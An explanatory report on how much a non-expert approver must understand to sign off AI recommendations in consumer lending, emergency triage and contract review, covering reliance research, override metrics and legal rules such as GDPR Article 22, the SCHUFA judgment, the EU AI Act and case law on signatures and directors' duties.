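# Approving AI outputs in lending, clinical triage and contract review: how much a non-expert needs to understand

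## What a non-expert's approval of an AI output is

Banks, hospitals and companies use AI systems that recommend a decision, which takes effect only after a member of staff approves it. That recorded approval is called a sign-off. The AI's output, or recommendation, may be a loan decision, an urgency level, a diagnosis, or a marked-up or summarised contract. Approvers override a recommendation when they depart from it, and escalate a case when they pass it to someone with more expertise instead of deciding it themselves.

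The person with authority to approve an AI output is often a non-expert, someone who could not reliably have produced or fully checked it alone. Non-experts include people with no training in the subject and professionals working outside their own field. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but a person's presence does not guarantee that errors get caught. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology and law, warns that overseers can add errors and that poor arrangements make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

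*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used in German consumer lending. A branch adviser at a bank enters a customer's details and sees a green, yellow or red light. Green means she should generally approve the loan, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reviews it largely independently of the system. The adviser knows her customers but cannot calculate how likely they are to default.

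A triage nurse in an emergency department sees a suggested urgency level for each new patient. She is the closest of the three to an expert because she assigns urgency levels for a living, but she cannot check a suggestion based on patterns in many thousands of past records.

A purchasing manager receives a supplier's contract with an AI tool's review, which summarizes the contract and marks a few clauses as risky. He knows what his company is buying and why, but he has never studied contract law. His signature commits the company.

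### Four things an approver might understand

The adviser could "understand" the green light in several ways. She may know the facts of the case, such as the customer's job, debts and plans. She may know the subject, which is credit risk for her, medicine for the nurse and contract law for the manager. She may know how often the system is wrong, on what kinds of case, and what information it never receives. Or she may know how the system gets from the data to the recommendation.

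People can easily have one of these without the others. An adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the bank's rating system had no way to represent this and recorded him as having no income. To spot the problem, the adviser needed the facts of the case and some idea of what the system lacked, but didn't need to know how it worked. In fact, the adviser was wrong about how it worked, calling it an AI, as other front-line staff did, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

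Someone can understand the subject or the system without knowing the facts of the case. A lawyer may know exactly what a limit on liability does without knowing that this supplier makes the one part the factory can't run without. The engineer who built a triage system may be able to trace every step of its calculation without knowing that the man in the waiting room has started to sweat. Knowing a tool's error record is different again, and can help even someone with little knowledge of the subject. Suppose the purchasing manager's company tried its tool on 200 old contracts and found that it often missed automatic-renewal terms in the annexes. He now knows to check the annexes, even if he knows little law.

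Organisations already make part of this distinction when they choose overseers. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they typically choose either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts, who are trained in how AI systems fail.

It is less clear how much a system's inner workings matter to an approver. Züger and colleagues consider it essential to know whether a system follows rules or learned from data, and they worry that staff who overestimate a system will trust it too much. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts. They did not compare the decisions of staff who understood the system with those of staff who did not, and the adviser in the severance case recognised the problem despite the misunderstanding.

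### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Experience can prevent overreliance, but it can also cause underreliance. One bank adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department refuse customers from a certain industry because the bank once had a default there. If the system recommended such a loan and the customer would have repaid it, the human introduced an error by refusing.

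People often make both errors, rejecting correct AI answers and accepting wrong ones. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When a person's own answer differed from the AI's and the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time. They were therefore only modestly more likely to switch when switching was right. I would not expect a purchasing manager to resist the AI's answer as much, because he often has no answer of his own.

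Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguishes two kinds of error that follow from it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information. For example, a nurse moves a patient down the queue because the system suggested it, despite an abnormal blood pressure reading in front of her. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared. Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and Conti found that the bias grows as mental load increases and as the output becomes harder to verify. High accuracy can make the bias worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

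Repetition probably has a similar effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" in people who must keep approving the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. After enough prompts, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from software development, but an adviser who sees a long run of green lights is in a similar position.

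Automation bias is only one possible cause of overreliance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If the purchasing manager signs without opening the annex because the summary looked complete, automation bias is a reasonable explanation. If he reads every page and sees the harmful clause but does not realise what it does, he has still relied on a wrong recommendation. More vigilance would not have helped him. If the annex never reached him, neither vigilance nor legal training would have helped. These last two situations matter a great deal for non-experts, so a warning to "stay alert" is not enough.

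### Why an agreement rate does not measure review

Managers can easily count how often an approver agrees with the system, but the count is close to useless as a measure of how well the approver reviews its outputs.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An approver who overturns exactly those 50 agrees with the system 95% of the time. An approver who overturns 50 at random agrees with it just as often, but since only one recommendation in twenty is wrong, she corrects two or three errors on average and reverses 47 or 48 recommendations that were right.

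Two other rates distinguish these approvers. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the approver corrects. The false override rate is the share of right recommendations that the approver overturns.

| Approver | Agreement | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns exactly the 50 wrong cases | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Overturns 30 wrong and 20 right cases | 95% | 60% | 2.1% | 40 |
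| Overturns 50 cases at random | 95% | 5% | 5% | about 95 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |

The random approver nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. The bank would have made fewer mistakes with an approver who signed everything unread, or with no approver.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, make the same point in a study of lending. If the AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, the final decisions could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time. This is because each override of a yes-or-no decision either corrects an error or introduces one. If the system's accuracy is *a* and the agreement rate *r* is no lower than *a*, final accuracy must lie between *a* − (1 − *r*) and *a* + (1 − *r*). For the example of 1,000 cases, that means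 between 90% and 100%. The range shrinks as agreement rises, and at 100% agreement the approver contributes nothing, so final accuracy equals the system's own.

A catch rate alone misleads too. Someone who overturned all 1,000 recommendations would catch every error and leave 950 wrong decisions behind. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, puts it briefly: a test that counts only corrected errors "rewards suspicion". It borrows a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise:

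*d′* = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false override rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The random approver scores zero because her two rates are equal. The approver who overturned 30 wrong outputs and 20 right ones scores about 2.3. Whether the review is worth having also depends on how often the system errs and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Researchers have been slow to stop using agreement as a measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right. *A Decision Theoretic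 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell cases apart separately.

Even the two better rates don't show whether an approver who correctly accepts a recommendation judged it or already held the same opinion. To tell these cases apart, most of the experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The branch adviser sees the light first, so her bank has no record of an earlier answer to compare with her decision.

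### What the approver is there to do

No approver needs to understand everything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that overseers know enough when they know enough to achieve the objectives of their role. The trouble is that the people who create the role rarely say what the objectives are. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, identify nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process, and one person may serve several of them at once:

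- corrective: to improve the decision
- resilience: to take over from the system, or stop it, when it fails
- justificatory: to give reasons for the decision
- dignitary: to show respect for the people whom the decision affects
- accountability: to carry the liability or the blame
- stand-in: to serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks
- friction: to slow the process down
- "warm body": to preserve a human job
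- interface: to help people deal with the system

An approver can correct an output only if they have the power to change it. What they need to understand depends on the error. To correct plain mistakes, they need to know the facts or the subject, and a record of past errors helps them decide where to look. Crootof and colleagues cite a system that Michigan used to detect benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud findings, and the reviewers may have seen different cases, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure their effect.

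Other corrections depend mainly on facts of the case that are missing from the system's data. A tool may estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, and a physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will discount the estimate. The severance payment was a similar problem, although Züger and colleagues would assign such work to a separate role, "special case handling", because bank staff have a mandate to remove unusual cases from automated processing altogether.

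To correct bias against a group of people, somebody needs a record of the system's errors over many decisions, broken down by group. An adviser who sees one refusal at a time cannot tell whether the system refuses one group too often.

To explain a result, an approver needs to understand how the system reached it, but does not need the power to change it. Suppose the adviser must tell a customer why the light was red. If she does not know which factors counted against him, she can still give a plausible reason from her general knowledge of lending, but it may have nothing to do with the actual refusal. An approver who must give reasons therefore needs some understanding of how the system works, or a faithful explanation of the individual result, even if she could have corrected many errors without either.

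Taking responsibility is more demanding. Crootof and colleagues think that a person might legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A nurse who is allowed to change a patient's urgency level but has only ten seconds to do it lacks the time. Sterz and colleagues add that an effective overseer must be able to stay focused on the task and must want to reduce the risk. An adviser whose bonus depends on how much she lends may understand that the AI's recommendation to lend is wrong and sign anyway.

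An organisation can also assign blame to someone who has none of this. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, call such a person a "liability sponge". This role requires no understanding, and neither does being present just so that the organisation can point to a human in the process. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in automated processes now serve as stand-ins of this second kind. They also note that people who want to protect jobs often argue that a human is needed to catch errors. So when a company says its purchasing manager "reviews" every AI-checked contract, readers still don't know whether he can send one back or whether anyone expects him to find what the tool missed.

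## What the law expects an approver to know

The rules on approving AI outputs are spread across data protection, credit, insurance, contract and company law, and no single law sets out what an approver must know. Most of the rules bind the organisation, not the employee who signs. Some depend on whether the approver can change the result, others on her qualifications, and a few on whether she has read the document herself. Few address how well she must understand the system.

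### When an approval counts as human involvement

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so lenders have a strong reason to involve one.

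Article 22 of the GDPR does not define what counts as real human involvement in a decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer rubber-stamps every score, the decision therefore still falls under Article 22, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The guidelines do not specify how much of the scoring the reviewer must understand.

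The leading court case on lending began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. The agency told her her score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

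In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that automatically producing a credit score is itself an automated individual decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". On those facts, the score played a "determining role" in granting credit and affected the applicant significantly.

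The judges also worried that treating only the lender's act as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its score, and the lender generally would not have the information to explain it.

The holding is narrower than many summaries of it. The CJEU set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and it did not examine what the lender's staff knew or how carefully they looked. It did not ban credit scores, but left the German court to decide whether national law authorised them. The holding also concerns a score that one organisation sends to another. A bank that shows its own system's result to its own adviser, as in the German traffic-light process, still faces the older question of whether the adviser has a real part in the decision.

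At a lender that buys in scores, the approver's signature therefore doesn't settle the matter. A record of low scores almost always leading to refusal is the kind of fact the judgment depended on.

Regulators enforce Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to a summary published by the European Data Protection Board in October 2026. It found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had told drivers too little about it. The case grew out of complaints by 171 French drivers and covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed. Because the authority classed the decisions as fully automated, the case is a poor guide to how much a human reviewer would have had to do.

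Article 22 could still change. The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR included a proposal to weaken it. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states dropped that proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the Parliament come next, and the 2018 text applies until they end.

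### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A significant decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make such decisions more freely than before if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, including health data, so a hospital has less freedom than a lender to automate decisions.

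The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has drafted the fullest description of an adequate approver in any of the rules covered here. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making, the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
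- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks"
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

These conditions apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have had no human involvement. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Involvement is not meaningful in another example, where a bank's system sets credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer complains.

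The fourth condition is the hardest for a non-expert to meet. The German adviser in the severance case mistook a system of fixed rules for an AI, so a strict reader of the draft might say that she did not understand the system's logic. The ICO does not say how much detail an approver must understand, and "logic" could mean anything from the main factors in a score to the way a model combines them. A bank could not train all its advisers as statisticians, but it could reasonably teach them the main factors and the cases that the system handles badly.

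The draft also treats the complexity of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, as a reason for more scrutiny, since reviewers may be unable to explain or challenge its results. An approval should therefore count less as involvement the harder it is for the approver to question the recommendation. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), lawyers at Arnold & Porter expected the guidance to lead to a statutory code that courts must take into account. On 13 November 2026, the regulator's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming.

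A tool labelled "decision support" can still count as automated decision-making. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO looked at employers who described their recruitment tools this way and found that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, classes a system that sorts incoming patients by urgency as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved. Review by a nurse may not change that classification if the nurse has no time to depart from the suggested level.

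### The EU AI Act, which does not yet apply to these approvals

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

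The law expects an overseer to understand the system's limits and what its output means. Neither article requires her to be able to reproduce the recommendation, and Article 14 qualifies its list with "as appropriate and proportionate". A branch adviser could plausibly meet this expectation if she knew what the light was based on, which customers it served badly, and how to refuse to follow it. But the Act does not define "necessary competence", so a court or regulator will have to decide whether she also needs to know about credit risk.

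Neither duty is in force in December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review reports a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The Act's list of stand-alone uses also includes emergency triage, so a triage tool's date may depend on whether it is also a medical device. The list does not mention ordinary commercial contract review.

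A bank can't leave its advisers untrained until the postponed rules take effect, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the same decisions.

### Competence and authority on paper

An organisation could satisfy most of these texts with a job description and a training certificate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that doing so would often achieve nothing. The EDPS says the paper is not a legal interpretation. It covers assumptions that organisations make about human overseers and, for each one, describes a case in which it failed.

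Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal authority to change a category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, the EDPS found that staff had the power and understanding to override a notice in theory, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they processed. Knowing more about the system would have helped the Polish advisers a little, but it would hardly have helped the Australian staff.

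These case histories show why approvers must be able to use their authority without being punished. They were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't show how often formal oversight fails. The EDPS also calls for enough time to review each case, but none of the binding rules in this section sets a minimum time.

The EDPS paper defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This is stricter than the ICO's five conditions, because a reviewer could meet all of them and still make decisions worse by overturning more right recommendations than wrong ones. The law mostly sets conditions for the review rather than requiring better decisions. This is understandable, since a regulator can inspect a training record more easily than it can find out which refused borrowers would have repaid.

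The EDPS proposes that organisations presume a process is automated when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and protect people accordingly. This would remove much of the advantage of having someone sign off as a formality. The proposal fits the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, where the court also focused on what determined the outcome rather than on who formally made the decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit

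Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. This duty dates from the 1970s and has no exception for AI.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons given for a refusal must reflect how the decision was made. If the refusal was based on a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. If a person decided by judgment, they must be factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. If the score fell into a grey band, where it neither approves nor refuses the application, and an employee then refused it, the reasons must include both scored factors and factors the employee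 reviewed.

A loan officer who confirms a red light and then searches the file for an acceptable reason has therefore got the law wrong, even if the reason is true of the applicant. She needs to know which factors lowered the score, but not much more, because the commentary allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The duty also rests on the lender as a whole, so software can supply the list of factors as long as the list accurately reflects what lowered the model's score.

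EU law goes further in one respect, because a person subject to a decision under Article 22 can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rijo reports that in February 2025 the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a company claiming a trade secret must put the claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result, and they did not want companies to hand over a formula. An approver could learn to pass on such an explanation ("with two more years in the job, the answer would have been yes") without understanding the mathematics, but somebody at the company has to make sure that it is true.

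### Effective challenge by someone other than the approver

American bank supervisors expect technical understanding from someone other than the approver. Their guidance on models has long relied on "effective challenge", a critical analysis by people who can get the model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 letter that had made the phrase standard. The new guidance describes challengers as having enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

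The guidance doesn't expect a branch adviser to validate the model herself. Experts assess its design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and watch for deterioration. People who use the output need a clear understanding of the model's limitations. This division of labour makes sense for non-experts, but it depends on the experts' findings reaching them. If the validators learn that a model underrates the self-employed and nobody tells the adviser, she signs without knowing about a flaw the bank has already found.

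The guidance has little legal force. The Federal Reserve says it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although unsafe practices still can. It excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software, so it sets no specific standard for a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

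### Clinicians who decide on medical necessity

Some American states require the approver to have expertise in the question the AI has answered. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may deny, delay or modify care on that ground, and that person must be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved". The reviewer must also consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

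This nearly rules out the non-expert approver. A licence alone is not enough, since a dermatologist may hold one and know little about spinal surgery. The statute requires no knowledge of the software. The assumption seems to be that a reviewer who can judge the case herself does not need to judge the tool. That is mostly right if she starts from the patient's record, but less convincing if she sees the software's answer first and has a hundred more files waiting, because the statute sets no minimum time for each review.

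Arizona and Texas have since passed their own laws. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a colleague or a machine. Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part.

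These laws protect patients against refusals to pay. They don't apply to a nurse who accepts a suggested urgency level in an emergency department, though a wrong level could harm a patient much faster than a wrong refusal to pay.

### Signing a contract without understanding it

Contract law requires a signer to know almost nothing about the document. The classic English authority is *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), in which a café owner bought a cigarette vending machine that soon stopped working. She had signed the order form without reading it, and a clause in small print excluded the seller's liability. The Court of Appeal held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer and it is "wholly immaterial" whether she has read the document. American and Australian courts follow much the same rule.

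The rule that a signature binds the signer has exceptions. Legislation controls some unfair terms, and courts occasionally release a signer who was fundamentally mistaken about what kind of document it was, though rarely one who was careless. Neither exception is likely to help a purchasing manager who relied on an AI summary that left out an automatic renewal. The supplier didn't mislead him, and his company is bound by the renewal.

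The law lets the manager sign a contract without understanding any of it, and still holds his company to it. This is because the supplier can't see what the manager understood, and contracts would be worth little if a party could escape them by proving it hadn't read them. The rule covers what the company owes the supplier, but whether the manager did his job depends on his employment terms and the company's approval policy.

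Lawyers have stricter duties. Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers do not have to become experts in the technology, but they must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the particular tool they use. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and the binding rules are those of each lawyer's state.

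In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested it on a smaller set, reading those contracts herself and finding the summaries accurate. Knowing how often the tool errs can therefore replace some of the reading. The example doesn't specify how large the set must be, and a small one may prove very little. If a tool misses a harmful clause in 2% of contracts, a lawyer who tests it on 20 has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misses (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

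Courts have been much less flexible about papers filed with them. In *Noland v Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but had not read it through before filing. The court fined him $10,000. It held that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", so checking the brief with other AI tools was not enough.

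The High Court in London reached a similar result in June 2025 in two cases heard together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had submitted a witness statement and other material based on legal research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The court held that lawyers who rely on the work of someone who used AI have the same duty to check it as lawyers who use AI themselves, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator.

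Opinion 512 allows sampling while courts demand complete checking, but the gap is easier to accept because the tasks differ. A lawyer can confirm in a minute whether a citation exists. To be certain that a summary hasn't left out a clause, the lawyer has to read the whole contract, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

### Directors who approved accounts they had not understood

The closest precedent for a non-expert's sign-off is *ASIC v Healey* (2011), a case about company accounts rather than AI. The Australian companies regulator sued the directors of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. The board had approved annual accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of US$1.75 billion. The directors had relied on the group's finance staff and outside auditors, all of whom had missed the errors. In effect, the directors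 were asked to approve expert work that most of them could not have produced themselves.

Justice Middleton of the Federal Court held that this reliance was not enough. Directors may delegate the preparation of accounts and don't need an accountant's knowledge. But they must read the accounts, understand them, and compare them with what they already know about the company. That requires basic financial literacy, such as knowing the difference between a debt due within a year and one due later. If something looks wrong, they must ask about it. The directors complained about the volume of board papers, and the judge answered that a board can control how much information it receives and insist on more time.

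These directors could have found the errors without using audit techniques. They knew, or should have known, that large debts were about to fall due, and the accounts in front of them showed otherwise. The bank adviser who knew about the severance payment was in the same position, as is a purchasing manager who knows he agreed to a one-year deal and finds a three-year term in the contract.

*Healey* is therefore more demanding than *L'Estrange* and less demanding than SB 1120. Signing a document unread still binds the company to an outsider, but a director who does so may have breached a duty to the company. The director does not need the auditor's expertise, however. The court took account of the difficulty when setting penalties. The non-executive directors received none beyond the declaration that they had broken the law, while the chief executive paid A$30,000 and the finance chief was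 barred from managing companies for two years.

*Healey* is a limited precedent for AI approvals. It rests on duties that Australian statute places on directors personally. A board also approves accounts only once or twice a year, with weeks to prepare, while a branch adviser may see several applications in a day. An employer who wanted to hold her to the *Healey* standard would have to give her time to read each file and someone she could question about it.

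| Rule | Person | Required understanding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Reviewer of a significant decision | The relevant data, with competence and authority to change the result, according to regulators' guidelines | In force since 25 May 2018 |
| SCHUFA judgment | Credit agency whose score a lender draws on strongly | None set for the lender's approver, whose signature does not take the score out of Article 22 | Binding since 7 December 2023 |
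| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Reviewer of a significant decision | The case data and the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to the ICO's draft | Articles in force since 5 February 2026; guidance still a draft |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseer of a high-risk system | Its capacities and limitations, the meaning of its output, and automation bias | Apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
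| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender that refuses credit | The factors that actually led to the refusal | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | Independent experts who challenge the model | The model's design, assumptions and performance; users need to know its limitations | Issued 17 April 2026; not binding |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed clinician at or for an insurer | The specific clinical issue and the patient's record | In force since 1 January 2025 |
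| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Enough to exercise independent medical judgment on each denial | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| *L'Estrange v Graucob* | Anyone who signs a contract | None | Still the general rule, with exceptions |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | US lawyer using generative AI | The tool's capabilities and limitations, with checks suited to the task | Advisory since July 2024 |
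| *Noland v Land of the Free* | Lawyer responsible for a court filing | Every citation, which the lawyer must personally read and verify | California precedent since September 2025 |
| *ASIC v Healey* | Company director approving accounts | The accounts themselves, basic accounting concepts, and any conflict with what the director knows | Australian precedent since 2011 |

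## Loan approval: what the approver sees and what overrides are worth

Lenders record what the system recommended, what the approver decided and whether the borrower repaid, so lending offers unusually good evidence on what overrides are worth. But lenders differ a lot in what they show the approver and how much they let her change.

### The traffic light in a German bank

Züger and colleagues studied German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. A customer applies online or with an adviser in a branch, and the bank's system combines an internal rating with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA. The internal rating is based on the customer's income, spending and account history. The outside score reflects facts such as missed payments, current loans and the number of credit cards. The bank's management writes the rules that turn the rating and score into a green, yellow or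 red light.

The adviser does some of her most useful work before the light appears, when she helps the customer fill in the form. Online forms of this kind have fixed fields and no room for free text. The man with the severance payment had nothing to enter as income. Parents on parental leave caused a similar difficulty when they applied for a home loan, until a member of staff suggested handling the whole application manually. Researchers call facts like these, which are hard to enter as data, soft information. Both facts are easy to understand, and the adviser only had to hear them and realise that the system had no place for them.

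Yellow cases go to risk analysts, who look at further criteria. A credit risk expert told the researchers that analysts sometimes approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation for other fields too.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of ways to reduce discrimination by AI, gives more reason for caution about sending uncertain cases to a person. A model may be uncertain about an applicant because it has little data on people like her. If its prediction favours a loan and the reviewer refuses, she is worse off than she would have been without a reviewer. When such refusals correlate with a protected characteristic, human review makes the discrimination worse. A reviewer could also approve an applicant whom the model underrates, but nothing in the design makes that likely to happen consistently.

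According to Züger and colleagues, staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to override the light, and a bonus for lending volume may make them less cautious than a bonus for accurate forecasts. At least one German lender gives staff a great deal of say, and will refuse a loan with good figures because an employee has a bad gut feeling about it. The interviews don't establish how often advisers override the light, or whether the borrowers in those cases repaid.

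### A half-hour meeting at a Chinese lender

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, could estimate the monetary value of overrides because a Chinese company that lends to small-business owners gave them its loan records. The company has tried three ways of making decisions. Loan officers decided from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 until mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how far the model could offset high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a broader range of borrowers, for whom soft information probably mattered more.

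An application now goes through five steps:

1. A customer officer helps the applicant apply and collects details about him and his business, including its accounts.
2. The model analyses these details along with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry, data vendors and records of personal spending.
3. The model produces a report that recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. It suggests terms even for applicants it would refuse.
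4. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes.
5. The loan officer decides whether to lend and on what terms, and writes down the reasons and anything new from the meeting.

These officers were experienced hires from other lenders. They could have assessed a small loan without the model but could not have checked its work on 20,000 variables, so they are only partly non-expert approvers.

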